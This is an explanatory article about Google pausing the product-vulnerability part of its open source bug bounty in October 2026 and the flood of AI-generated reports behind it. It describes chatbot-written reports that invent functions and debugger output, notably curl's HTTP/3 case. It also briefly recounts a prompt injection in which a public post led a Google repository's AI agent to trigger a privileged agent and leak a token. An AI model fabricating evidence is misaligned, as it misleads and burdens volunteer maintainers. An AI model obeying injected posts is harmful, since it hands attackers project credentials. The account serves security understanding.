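# Google's October 2026 pause of its open source bug bounty, and the flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports

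## What a bug bounty is and what happens to a report

On 1 October 2026 Google paused part of its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program (OSS VRP) and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, which are security flaws in a project's own code. Since 2022 the programme has paid outsiders who find flaws in the open source software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Google said it stopped because of a steep rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid, which had overwhelmed its engineers and the maintainers who check reports (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

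The OSS VRP is a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a security flaw in an organisation's software and reports it privately to that organisation. Some organisations receive reports directly, and others use a commercial platform such as HackerOne. Open source software suits bug bounties because its code is public, so anyone can search it for flaws without asking first. Maintainers, many of them unpaid, look after an open source project and decide which changes go in.

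### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any behaviour that a program's developers did not want. CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability in *Vulnerability* as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* gives maintainers a more practical test, which is whether the bug compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data.

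A buffer overflow can happen when a program sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a host name, then copies in whatever name it receives without checking the length. A 300-byte name overwrites the next 44 bytes of memory. If the name comes from an attacker's server, the attacker chooses those 44 bytes, which may be enough to crash the program or, in a bad case, make it run the attacker's own instructions. If the same faulty code is in a test script that only the developers run, on names they typed themselves, no attacker can supply the long name. Somebody should still fix the code, but it is a bug and not a vulnerability.

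The curl project has had both cases in this example. curl is a tool and library for transferring data over networks, with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg created it and leads its development. In October 2023 the maintainers disclosed a real buffer overflow that they rated high in severity, and Stenberg (2023), in *Daniel's week, October 13, 2023*, called it curl's worst vulnerability in a long time. In 2025 somebody reported a buffer overflow in one of curl's test servers. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, listed that report as "slop", the maintainers' word for AI-generated reports that look professional but are false or empty. The project's current disclosure policy excludes test code, so even a real overflow there would be rejected.

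Projects partly choose where to draw the line between a bug and a vulnerability. curl's maintainers also don't count small memory leaks, flaws in experimental features that are off by default, or most crashes that a malicious server can cause as vulnerabilities. Yet a crash makes a program unavailable, and availability is one of the three properties in OpenSSF's test. An accurate report can therefore be valid in one programme but not in another.

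### The path of a report

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described how his project, curl, handled a report in September 2025, when it still paid bounties. The reporter filled in a form on HackerOne that only the reporter and curl's security team could read. Privacy matters because attackers can exploit a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. The team consisted of seven long-standing maintainers, who received three or four reports a week and usually sent a first reply within an hour.

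The recipient then triages the report, which is a first examination to decide whether the flaw is real, new and a security matter, and how serious it is. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* recommends checking scope first, since a report about somebody else's product needs no further work even if it is true. Next, the recipient tries to reproduce the flaw. A good report includes a reproducer, also called a proof of concept, which is a file, program or set of steps that triggers the flaw on the recipient's machine. Running it may take a virtual machine, a test network and a debugger, which is a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory.

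Reproducing a crash shows the maintainer that the bug exists. The maintainer still has to establish reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get the dangerous input to the faulty code, and what the attacker would gain. CERT/CC gives the example of a reporter who assumes that the attacker has system privileges. Such an attacker can already do a great deal of damage, so the reporter needs to explain what more the flaw would allow. At curl, this assessment took between hours and several days and usually involved several team members. Most reports did not get past this stage.

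Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do and how easily. Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a short standard description of a flaw into a score of up to 10. CERT/CC's *Prioritization* warns that no scoring system is precise enough to justify hard cut-offs, such as ignoring everything below 7. curl's maintainers consider CVSS broken and instead rate flaws as low, medium, high or critical. Of about eighty vulnerabilities they confirmed in roughly five years, they rated two above medium.

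The team must also check for duplicates, meaning reports of a flaw that somebody has already reported or the project already knows about. Duplicates can be hard to spot because two people may describe the same faulty line of code by different symptoms, and a maintainer may have to understand both reports before seeing that they match.

Next, somebody writes the fix. In an open source project, a public fix can reveal the flaw to attackers who watch the code for changes. curl's maintainers therefore prepare fixes for high and critical flaws in a private copy of the code and merge them into the public one no more than 48 hours before a release. They warn a closed mailing list of operating system distributors up to a week before the release. For low and medium flaws, they now ask reporters to file the problem in the public bug tracker.

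On release day the project publishes an advisory, a notice that explains the flaw, lists the affected versions and any workaround, and credits the finder. The advisory includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that everyone who tracks security flaws can use to refer to that flaw. The overflow of October 2023 is CVE-2023-38545. The curl project is one of the organisations authorised to issue these numbers, in its case for its own code. A smaller project can request one from MITRE, which administers the system.

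The finder could claim a reward from the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, only after the curl team had closed and disclosed the report. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). curl has since ended its bounty.

A company splits these jobs among its employees. Shopify's *A Look Inside Our Bug Bounty Process* describes a triager at the online shopping company who checks scope and eligibility, then confirms the flaw with whoever owns the affected system, before security staff and engineers assess it together. Google has told people who report flaws to expect triage within a few days, up to two weeks of further processing, and a reward decision two or three weeks after staff have filed a bug against the product. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, a panel of senior security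 staff meets every week to set the amounts, starting from the most dangerous attack they can think of. For Google's browser project, the panel also considers the quality of the report and whether the finder proposed a patch, and the finance department sends the money, according to Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue*.

In a volunteer project, the same person often triages the report, fixes the bug and writes the advisory. OpenSSF suggests that a project with one to five maintainers may make all of them its response team. Stenberg, in the talk that Brockmeier covered, put the median number of maintainers at one, and that person often works in their spare time. In Google's open source programme, the company pays the reward, but maintainers do part of the checking.

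### What the money buys

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) points out that software makers are not the only ones who can find flaws in their products. An outsider who finds one can report it, publish it, exploit it, sell it or forget about it. OpenSSF notes that some of the incentives against reporting are financial. A bug bounty offers finders money to disclose flaws privately instead, which means telling the maintainers first and giving them time to fix the problem.

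A bounty also encourages people to look for flaws. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk of 6 October, Stenberg (2026) called the years before generative AI the "artisanal era", when finding a flaw took a person's time and energy, and described the bounty as money to get people to spend both on curl. By July 2025 curl's bounty had brought in 81 genuine vulnerabilities for a little over $90,000, a low price of about $1,100 each. A project that pays only for results doesn't pay for the many searches that find no flaw.

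Somebody still has to read the wrong reports, however, and the design of a bug bounty doesn't account for that time. For years this hardly mattered, because writing a convincing account of a memory error required studying the code, and a person who had done so had a fair chance of noticing when there was no error. When people hadn't studied the code, their reports made that obvious.

By the time Stenberg wrote *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), curl had received 415 reports under its bounty. Of these, 64 were confirmed vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the remaining two thirds were neither. Stenberg wrote that rubbish reports had never been a big problem because the team could spot and discard them quickly. The bounty could therefore keep running even when most reports were wrong, as long as the team could recognise the wrong ones quickly.

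CERT/CC's advice on triage depends on the same condition. Its analysts first presume that a report is credible, because a bit of extra work on the occasional bad report is better than turning away a good one. They then give more credence to reports with precise detail about what is affected, an attack scenario, suggested mitigations, and a proof of concept or steps to reproduce, and less to reports that are vague, misuse technical terms or include pages of raw tool output. These signs are sensible, but most of them measure the reporter's effort, and they are evidence that a report is true only while a false report of the same quality takes similar effort to write.

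### Anatomy of a fabricated report

Language models ended that. Stenberg told the FOSDEM open source conference in February 2026 that anybody can now ask a chatbot to find a security problem in curl and make it sound horrible, and that it costs next to nothing. Some people do it for the reward, but he thinks many others sincerely believe the model has found something they ought to report. The submitter doesn't need to understand any of the report. When a maintainer asks a question, the submitter pastes it into the chatbot and pastes the answer back. Stenberg describes the human as only "a copy-and-paste proxy" in his slides for the talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026).

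His standard example is a report that curl received in May 2025 from an account called evilginx. A copy survives as *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025). HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, and it lets a server send several streams of data at once. The reporter claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and that this loop would corrupt curl's memory and perhaps let the attacker run code.

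The submission had everything a triager might ask for. It gave the curl version, 8.13.0, and included commands for setting up a modified server, the server's source code and a script to launch the attack. It also had instructions for catching the crash in the debugger gdb at a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, followed by gdb's output, including the memory address of the crash. One of the processor's registers (the small slots that hold the values it is working on) supposedly contained 0x4141414141414141. In that number, 41 is the code for the letter A. The attack script sends long runs of As, so finding them in a register would suggest to a security engineer that the attacker's data had overwritten memory. The reporter finished with a rule for detecting the attack, advice on hardening and a risk rating of high.

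Stenberg, who was still showing this report as an example in October 2026, says that the function it names does not exist, the debugger session and register values were made up, and nothing crashes. The function's name looks plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. The gdb output appeared under the heading "Expected Output", which in hindsight suggests that nobody had run anything. curl's team closed the report as not applicable, but Stenberg admits that he wasted far too much time on it first.

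This report does very well against CERT/CC's list because it is specific, describes an attack scenario, offers mitigations and includes a proof of concept. Its faults appear only when somebody searches the source code for the function or runs the script. An earlier fabricated report was even harder to check. In December 2023 a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes before asking the reporter where the overflow was. The reporter replied with more inventions, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

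A report's prose can raise suspicion sooner. The signs Stenberg looks for include excessive politeness, perfect English, a title with every word capitalized, heavy use of bullet points and excessive length. He does not reject reports for these signs, because honest reporters use AI to translate or tidy their English, and the report may describe a real flaw. Requiring a reproducer is a stronger filter, provided the recipient runs it.

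According to Stenberg's October slides, invented bugs had become rare at curl by autumn 2026, but the volume of reports stayed high. Most reports are now well made and technically correct. AI models are good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security, and many people run the same tools on the same code, which produces duplicates. In March, Google warned of both hallucinated bugs and low-impact issues in AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). A maintainer can expose an invented crash within minutes by running a reproducer, but still has to trace who controls the input to recognize a real crash that no attacker can cause.

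## Google's open source reward programme from 2022 to April 2026

Google worried about worthless bug reports long before language models could write them. In October 2013 it wanted to improve the security of open source software that other people maintained, such as OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, and libpng, a library for reading images. Michal Zalewski of Google's security team wrote that an ordinary bug bounty could easily backfire, because bounties bring in enough spurious reports alongside valid ones to "completely overwhelm a small community of volunteers", and because fixing a problem often takes more effort than finding it. So Google paid for patches instead. Contributors sent patches to a project's maintainers, and once the maintainers had merged a patch into the code, its contributor could claim $500 to $3,133.70 from Google, as McCallion reported in *Google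 launches open source bug bounty programme*. A vulnerability report without a patch did not qualify under those terms, although a reader of the announcement, Google's *Going beyond vulnerability rewards* (2013), asked in the comments whether one with an explanation would count.

On 30 August 2022 Google launched the OSS VRP, a conventional bounty for open source software that it released itself. Its other bounty programmes, the first of them nearly twelve years old, had by then paid more than $38 million for over 13,000 reports. Google (2022) gave the growth of supply chain attacks as its reason for the launch, citing a 650% rise in a year. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that other software depends on, or with the systems that build and deliver it.

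Google named two incidents from 2021. In one, intruders at Codecov, a company that makes software testing tools, altered a script that its customers ran on their own build machines. In the other, Log4j, a logging library used in many Java programs, had a flaw in its own code that attackers could exploit wherever a program used the library. The OSS VRP covered both kinds of problem but paid very different rewards for them.

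### What the programme covered

The programme covered the latest versions of all open source software in the public repositories of Google's GitHub organisations, plus selected repositories on other sites. A repository stores a project's code and its history. Google's *Adapting open source practices to an AI-first world* (2026) reports that the company still maintains more than 5,000 public repositories on GitHub. They range from Go, which huge numbers of programs depend on, to sample code and research experiments.

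The rules Google had in place in 2025 also covered a repository's settings, such as who may change the code and which scripts run automatically when somebody proposes a change. Flaws closely tied to Google Cloud or Google's AI products went to separate programmes, whose teams were better placed to assess them, as Poireault (2026) explained in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

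Most programs include packages written by other people, called dependencies, and a flaw in a dependency can endanger the whole program. Google accepted reports about dependencies, but the finder had to tell the package's maintainers first and wait until 30 days after they released a fix. The finder also had to show that the flaw could affect Google's software. Without that condition, anybody could have run a tool that lists outdated packages and filed a report for each one. Google excluded the outside services where it hosts and builds code, because it cannot authorise people to attack another company's systems, but it accepted reports about its own settings on those services.

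Google sorted reports into three categories. One was supply chain vulnerabilities, which let an attacker alter what users receive even if the project's own code has no flaw. In an example from Google's *OSS VRP* page, a script that runs automatically on proposed changes leaks a token, which is a password for programs. The token gives write access to the project's main branch, the central copy of its code.

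In August 2026, The Hacker News reported a case that shows how such an attack can work. The repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building AI agents, used one AI agent to read users' public posts and another, with more privileges, to fix code. Researchers at Pillar Security showed that a post could manipulate the reading agent into writing the command that started the fixing agent. The command worked because it came from a trusted account. The researchers could then run their own code on the project's build machine and copy the account's access token. Google deleted the automation. The Python package that users download was not flawed.

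A product vulnerability is a flaw in the code that users run. Google's examples included memory corruption in code that reads files or network messages, and failures in functions that remove dangerous content from web pages. Another was path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside its permitted folder. Insecure sample code in a project's documentation could also count. One valid report concerned code in Angular that ignored a restriction on embedded pages, which could have let an attacker run scripts inside someone else's web application.

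The remaining category, "other security issues", covered lapses that are not technical flaws in the software. For example, a developer might publish a personal project containing a password that gives write access to a Google project.

Google limited product vulnerabilities to flaws that substantially affected the confidentiality or integrity of user data. This left out availability, the remaining property in OpenSSF's test, so a flaw that could only crash a program did not obviously qualify. Google also generally refused to pay for mistakes made by users of its libraries. For example, if a function's documentation says it expects text that has already been cleaned, and another company's program passes it raw text from the internet, the fault is in that company's program.

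This exclusion matters a lot for AI-generated reports. Whether an attacker can get a bad value into a library function depends on the programs that call it, which may be in any codebase. A language model that analyses only the function can correctly report that a check is missing, but the function alone may not show whether the caller was supposed to perform that check.

### What Google paid

In 2025 Google still divided its projects into three tiers. At launch the flagship tier had five projects: Go, Angular, the build tool Bazel, the data format Protocol Buffers and the operating system Fuchsia. The low-priority tier covered samples, experiments, research code and projects no longer in development. The standard tier covered every other software repository. The typical rewards were:

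| Category | Flagship | Standard | Low-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | $3,133.70 to $31,337 | $1,337 to $13,337 | Nothing |
| Product vulnerabilities | $500 to $7,500 | $101 to $3,133.70 | Nothing |
| Other security issues | $1,000 | $500 | Nothing |

The odd amounts are a hackers' joke, since 31337 spells "eleet" in calculator digits, as iTnews noted in *Google attracting bounty hunters to open source projects*. On flagship projects, the highest reward for a supply chain vulnerability was about four times the highest for a product vulnerability, and the lowest was about six times the lowest. That fits the reason Google gave for starting the programme. An attacker who steals a publishing password can put code into every new copy of a package, while a flaw in the package harms only users an attacker can reach through it.

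As in Google's other programmes, a panel set the exact reward according to the most dangerous attack it could think of, so a finder who had overlooked the worst use of a flaw was still paid for it. The panel could pay less if an attack depended on another, undiscovered bug or required the victim to do something unusual. It typically paid only once per root cause, so ten crashes from the same missing check would earn one reward. It sometimes added about $1,000 for a clever finding, and Google normally doubled rewards that finders gave to charity.

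This was generous to finders, but it left Google's staff with a lot of work. The reporter supplied a flaw and some idea of its consequences, and they worked out what an attacker could really do with it. Google did ask for a proof of concept that builds against a recent version, a crash dump (a record of the program's state when it failed), steps to reproduce the flaw, its impact and an attack scenario. The fabricated HTTP/3 report to curl included some form of nearly all of these.

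### The programme's numbers in 2025

Researchers submitted 192 reports to the OSS VRP in 2025, and Google rewarded 62 of them, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. That is fewer than four reports a week, about as many as curl's security team was getting for a single project. Google's cloud programme handled 1,774 reports that year.

SecurityWeek put the year's open source rewards at more than $327,000. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reported a record total of over $17 million across all the company's programmes, so open source accounted for about 2%. The average open source reward was roughly $5,300, well above the usual maximum for a product vulnerability in a standard project. Much of the money must therefore have gone to supply chain reports or flagship projects, unless the panel often exceeded the amounts in its reward table.

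Google paid for nearly a third of the reports. By comparison, curl's maintainers had confirmed about 15% of their bounty reports by the start of 2024. The share of reports to Google that were valid was probably higher than a third, because Google didn't pay for accurate reports about low-priority projects and usually didn't pay for a second report of a known flaw.

In 2025 Google received a manageable number of reports, and a fair proportion of them were valid. However, the figures combine all three categories, and the validity rate for product vulnerabilities alone could already have been much lower. Supply chain reports may have been better than product reports because a leaked password is quicker to check than a memory error.

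### The March 2026 proof rule

In March 2026 Google's engineers wrote on the company's blog for bug hunters that the OSS VRP was seeing a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". According to Keverenge, they complained that some reports contained invented explanations of how to trigger a vulnerability. Others identified real coding errors, such as buffer overflows, but in unreachable code or where they had little effect on security.

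Reports of genuine errors were probably harder to dismiss. In the earlier example, a function copies a host name into 256 bytes of memory without checking its length. If the only code that calls the function refuses names longer than 100 bytes, the missing check is a real mistake that a careful programmer might fix, but no attacker can use it. A report could describe the mistake accurately and be wrong only in concluding that it is a vulnerability. To reject that report, somebody has to find every place in the program that calls the function.

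Google responded by requiring stronger proof for reports of memory corruption in its most important projects. By then, it had moved to four project tiers, from OT0 for flagship projects to OT3 for low-priority ones, with OT2 as the standard. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) reports that for OT0 and OT1, a finder now had to reproduce the memory corruption bug through an existing OSS-Fuzz target or point to a patch that the maintainers had already merged.

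OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service for fuzzing open source projects. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzing a library requires fuzz targets, also called harnesses, which are short functions that take any string of bytes and pass it to the code under test. A target for an image library might pass the bytes to the library's decoder as if they were an image file.

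A reporter who used this route could therefore supply the proof as a single file. The recipient runs the existing target on the file, using a tool that stops the program at the first illegal memory access, and sees whether it stops. This check doesn't require following the reporter's explanation or setting up a special server. A made-up report like the HTTP/3 one would fail it immediately, because the function it described doesn't exist and so can't be made to crash.

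Requiring an existing target also helps exclude bugs that outside data can't trigger. If reporters could write their own targets, they could call any internal function directly with values that the real program would never give it. In the example of the 256-byte name, a new target could pass a 300-byte name straight to the faulty function and cause a real crash. An existing target is more likely to pass its input through the same code as outside data, which would reject the name before it reached the function.

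In its post about the March change, Google wrote that for "certain tiers" it would ask for "higher-quality proof", such as a merged patch or a crash reproduced through OSS-Fuzz, to filter out low-quality reports. Some of the press described the change as a ban on AI. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quoted this passage but opened with the much broader claim that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to the programme.

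The rule applied whether a person or a language model had written the report. Even a report written entirely by a model could qualify, but every report needed either a file that crashed an existing target or a merged patch. Google had good reason to prefer this to a ban on AI-written reports, since it would have had no reliable way to tell who had written a report, and some of the AI-assisted ones were presumably correct.

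### What the proof rule left open

The rule applied only to memory corruption. Reporters could still submit claims of path traversal, failures to sanitize web content, bad default settings and insecure documentation without the new proof, although a language model can write a plausible account of a bad default setting as easily as one of a buffer overflow. Go and Angular, two of the original flagship projects, use languages that prevent most memory corruption, so the rule can have done little for the people who check reports about them.

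Even for memory corruption, a crash in a fuzzing harness doesn't prove the library is at fault, because harnesses have bugs too. A harness that skips a required setup step can crash a library that works correctly in every real program. FuzzingBrain, a project on automated fuzzing, audited 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and filed 53 fixes for them, 45 of which have since been verified or merged. The audit checked, among other things, whether each harness used the library as its interface requires and respected the program's security boundary.

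If the harness is sound, the crash shows that the bug exists and that input can reach it through the entry point the harness tests. Someone at Google still had to decide whether the bug threatened the confidentiality or integrity of user data or only stopped the program, and the panel still had to work out the worst possible attack. The rule also did not address duplicates, since two different crash files can come from the same missing check.

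The rule also excluded some real flaws. OSS-Fuzz can only test code that its fuzz targets reach, so a serious memory error elsewhere in a project could not meet the fuzzing condition. Outside help might be most valuable in that code, since OSS-Fuzz already tests the rest continuously. Anyone who found such an error had to get a patch merged instead.

The patch option brought back Google's 2013 condition that maintainers had to accept a change before anyone got paid. An accepted patch is good evidence that a report isn't pure invention, because a maintainer who knows the code has looked at the change and wanted it. It is much weaker evidence of a vulnerability, because maintainers often merge harmless improvements and could easily accept a two-line patch that adds a missing length check to unreachable code.

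Patches also take time to review. This option moved some of the checking from Google's triage team to the maintainers of individual projects, who would now hear first from people who needed a patch merged to claim a reward. In 2013 the work of writing a patch probably deterred most opportunists, but by 2026 a coding model could produce the patch along with the report. A public patch could also reveal the flaw before Google had assessed its severity.

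### The April update

The following month Google updated the post and stopped offering rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities and other security issues in OT2 and OT3, Rudra reported. It also lowered the top reward for a supply chain vulnerability in an OT2 project to $3,133.70. In 2025 the maximum for standard projects had been $13,337.

This changed little for OT3, the low-priority tier, where Google had paid nothing in 2025 either. Finders lost only public credit, though that can matter to researchers building a reputation. The change was much larger for OT2, the standard tier, which had been the default for every software repository that didn't belong elsewhere, including libraries that Google publishes as stable and outside developers build on. Someone who found a path traversal flaw in one of those libraries could have earned up to $3,133.70 a year earlier, but now got neither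 money nor credit.

The March rule raised the standard of proof for one kind of flaw in the top tiers, while the April update gave people less reason to look for product vulnerabilities of any kind in the lower tiers. Google could expect the update to discourage anyone running a model over thousands of repositories in the hope of a few payments. It would have less effect on the people Stenberg had noticed at curl who pass on a chatbot's findings in good faith, because they were not after money.

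It also discouraged people whose reports were correct. The original programme had paid them to disclose flaws privately, and Google removed that incentive for product vulnerabilities in OT2 projects. Google evidently judged that the good reports it would lose were worth less than the time its staff would save. SecurityWeek reported that Google was also cutting many of its rewards for Chrome bugs that spring.

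From April, Google rewarded product vulnerabilities only in OT0 and OT1, and required the new proof for memory corruption flaws. It still paid up to $31,337 for supply chain vulnerabilities in flagship projects.

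## The pause of 1 October 2026

On 1 October Google's bug bounty team wrote on X that it was "temporarily no longer accepting OSS VRP product vulnerability submissions". It blamed a "significant rise in automated submissions" and said that the "vast majority" of them were "not valid". Google also added a notice to the programme's rules. Markovic reports that in the notice the company said it would "reformat and work on this aspect of the OSS VRP" and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

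The pause went much further than the two earlier changes. The March rule applied to memory corruption in the top two tiers, and the April update withdrew money and credit in the lower two. Since October, Google has not accepted any new product vulnerability reports in any of the four tiers, and its reward table no longer lists amounts for them.

Refusing a report is also a bigger step than declining to pay for it. According to *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* (Arntz, 2026), Intel now runs a no-bounty programme on the platform Intigriti, reportedly to stop a flood of AI-generated reports. People can still report flaws to Intel through that programme without being paid, but they cannot file new product vulnerabilities with the OSS VRP, even for free.

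| Report | Status since 1 October 2026 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| New product vulnerability | Closed in all tiers | None |
| Product vulnerability filed before 1 October | Still in process | Unaffected by the pause |
| Flaw in some Google Cloud repositories that affects a Cloud product | Possible through the Cloud programme | Under the Cloud programme's rules |
| Supply chain vulnerability | Open | From $500 (OT2) to $31,337 (OT0) |
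| Other security issue | Apparently open | None in OT2 and OT3 |

The last row is partly an inference. Google's announcement doesn't mention "other security issues", the category for lapses such as a password in a developer's personal project. Google closed only product vulnerabilities, so it presumably still accepts reports in this category. Since April it has given neither money nor credit for them in OT2 and OT3, so it could still pay for them only in OT0 and OT1.

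A week into the pause, Rudra noticed that the programme's overview page still offered up to $7,500 for product vulnerabilities. Anyone who read that page but not the rules could have prepared a report that Google would refuse.

### A partial suspension

The pause exempted supply chain reports, but several news stories described it as a suspension of the whole programme. Poireault opened by saying that Google had suspended its open source bounty until 2027, and mentioned the exception only further down. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, also wrote that Google had suspended the programme, and gave $31,337 as the top reward it used to pay. Google still offers that amount, which is the top reward for a supply chain vulnerability in a flagship project. The usual maximum for a product vulnerability was $7,500.

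Google promised an update by the end of March, which could bring new rules, a longer pause or a permanent closure, so "until 2027" is also too definite. Google does seem to intend to resume the program in some form. It calls the change temporary, and the rules that Markovic quotes still define which product vulnerabilities are in scope, although Google currently accepts no reports of them.

### Other reward programmes

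Google suggested two alternatives to researchers. They could look for flaws that fall under its other reward programmes, or they could write patches.

The other programmes mostly cover products and services that Google runs. In early 2025, Google defined the scope of its Cloud and main programmes as products or web services that handle "reasonably sensitive user data". A flaw in a library doesn't fall within that scope by itself.

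Suppose a researcher finds that a Google library for unpacking archives can write files outside its intended folder. Under the old rules, the flaw could qualify on its own if the project was in a high enough tier. To qualify under one of the other programmes, the researcher would probably have to find a Google service that uses the library to unpack strangers' archives, then show that the attack works there. The researcher can't do this if only other companies use the library that way. But when the researcher succeeds, Google gets a much better report, because a working attack on a real service proves that an attacker can reach the flaw.

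Google has since raised some rewards elsewhere. On 13 October it quadrupled the base rates for memory safety flaws in Chrome (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). In early November it introduced a $250,000 top reward for cloud research that demonstrates full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). Neither change reopened the OSS VRP to product reports.

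### The Patch Rewards Program

The second alternative goes back to Google's 2013 approach of paying for patches to open source software rather than for reports. A March 2025 version of Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* lists rewards from $100 to $15,000, and Rudra gives the same range for October 2026.

The programme covers different software from the OSS VRP. It has two tiers, unrelated to OT0 to OT3. The first is a list of projects that Google chooses, and the second is every project that uses OSS-Fuzz. Many of these projects aren't Google's, since the programme aims to protect software that Google and others depend on. A Google project in neither tier doesn't qualify.

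A researcher first sends the patch to the project's maintainers and works with them until they accept it. The researcher can fill in Google's form only after the patch has stayed in the code for a month. A panel then sets the reward according to the patch's complexity and impact, and may split the money with the maintainers if the patch took a lot of their time. Google won't intervene if the maintainers don't want the patch.

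This requires much more of a researcher than a report did. Someone who is good at finding vulnerabilities may not know how to write a change that fits a project's coding standards, passes its tests and doesn't cause problems for existing users. The researcher also takes on more risk, because a correct patch earns nothing if volunteers are too busy to review it.

Google is also paying for a different kind of work, since its examples of qualifying patches are mostly improvements that prevent a whole family of flaws. A contributor might put the code that reads untrusted files in a sandbox, so that an attacker who takes over that code can do little else. Another might replace a C++ component with one in Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors. Google decides case by case whether a patch that fixes only a single vulnerability qualifies.

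The 300-byte host name shows how much this affects pay. If an attacker really can supply the long name and take control of the program, the flaw could have earned up to $7,500 as a product vulnerability in a flagship project. But the panel now judges the patch, even if the analysis took days, and a line or two that checks the name's length might well count as a "one-liner". That pays $500 in the first tier and $100 in the second, if the panel accepts the patch at all.

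A one-line fix for a crash that no attacker can exploit generally earns nothing. That excludes many of the accurate but unimportant findings that Google complained about in March. Google also asks contributors to submit no more than three patches a month. This limit rarely affects someone who writes patches by hand, but it removes most of the profit from running a model over thousands of repositories.

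These conditions protect Google's panel better than they protect maintainers. A person with a coding model can send forty patches to forty projects, see which ones the maintainers accept, and submit the best three to Google. The maintainers still have to review all forty. Google asks contributors to respect the time of "fellow volunteers", but it can't enforce this before someone submits a patch to Google.

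The Patch Rewards Program also can't replace the OSS VRP for reporting flaws privately. By the time someone can submit Google's form, the patch has been in the public code for at least a month, and an attacker could have worked out the flaw from it. Anyone who finds a dangerous flaw still has to tell the maintainers privately first, through whatever channel the project offers.

### Why supply chain reports stayed open

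Google didn't explain why it kept accepting supply chain reports. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) points to the potentially massive reach of supply chain attacks. This is plausible, since Google started the OSS VRP because of such attacks and has always paid the most for reports that help prevent them.

These reports are probably also easier to check. If someone reports a leaked password for publishing a package, Google can check in its own systems whether the password works and what it permits, so a false report should take minutes to reject.

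There may also have been fewer supply chain reports, but that could change because software can search for these flaws too. In June 2026 The Hacker News reported that Novee Security had scanned about 30,000 high-impact repositories for a weakness in their automated workflows, the scripts that build and test code. More than 300 were fully exploitable, and the affected organisations included Google and Microsoft. An attacker needed only a free account to push code or steal credentials.

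Novee's scan supports Google's decision to keep this category open, because the programme exists to catch flaws that let a stranger publish code as Google. But it also shows that one scan can produce hundreds of reports. People who were running models on Google's code for money now have a reason to look for supply chain flaws instead. Google may get many more of these reports, although the bad ones should take less time to handle.

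### What Google has not published

Google gave no figures with its announcement, and the last public ones are for 2025. It isn't known how many reports arrived in 2026, which projects they concerned, or how many hours Google's staff and the maintainers spent on them.

Google also didn't say whether the "automated submissions" came from AI tools, as The Hacker News pointed out. Most of the press assumed they did, and Google's complaint in March about AI-generated reports makes this very likely. Still, older scanning tools can also produce reports in bulk, and Google hasn't explained how it recognised automated reports.

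The meaning of "not valid" matters even more, because the term could cover invented crashes, real crashes that no attacker can cause, duplicates and reports about code outside the programme, which all call for different remedies. Requiring a reproducer would stop invented crashes but not duplicates, because every copy of a correct report would come with a working reproducer. If most of the invalid reports were duplicates, the models would be finding real flaws, and Google's problem would be that too many people were finding the same ones.

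It is also unclear from "the vast majority" how many good reports Google was receiving. Suppose that 95% of automated reports were invalid, which would fit Google's statement. If 300 had arrived, 15 would have been valid, and Google could reasonably decide that they weren't worth the trouble. If 3,000 had arrived, 150 would have been valid, more than twice the 62 that the programme rewarded in all of 2025, and the pause would be keeping out reports of many real flaws.

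Google also hasn't released information showing whether the March proof rule worked. If bad reports of memory corruption fell after March while bad reports of other flaws kept rising, that would be a good argument for extending the rule to more kinds of flaw. If people just attached useless crash files, other projects should know before they copy the rule. By early December, Google did not appear to have said anything further about the future of product reports.

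### Arguments about the pause

Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, gives arguments for and against the pause. One argument for it is that engineers and maintainers can fix real flaws instead of spending a disproportionate amount of time disproving reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) includes an estimate that disproving a report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's unbudgeted time. The pause doesn't clear Google's existing reports, but it stops the queue from growing while Google works on better controls. Arntz suggests compulsory proofs of concept, minimum standards of evidence and limits on how often people can submit.

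Google already had a standard of evidence for memory corruption, and it already limited people to three patches a month in the Patch Rewards Program. Arguably, it could have applied similar limits to product reports instead of closing the programme.

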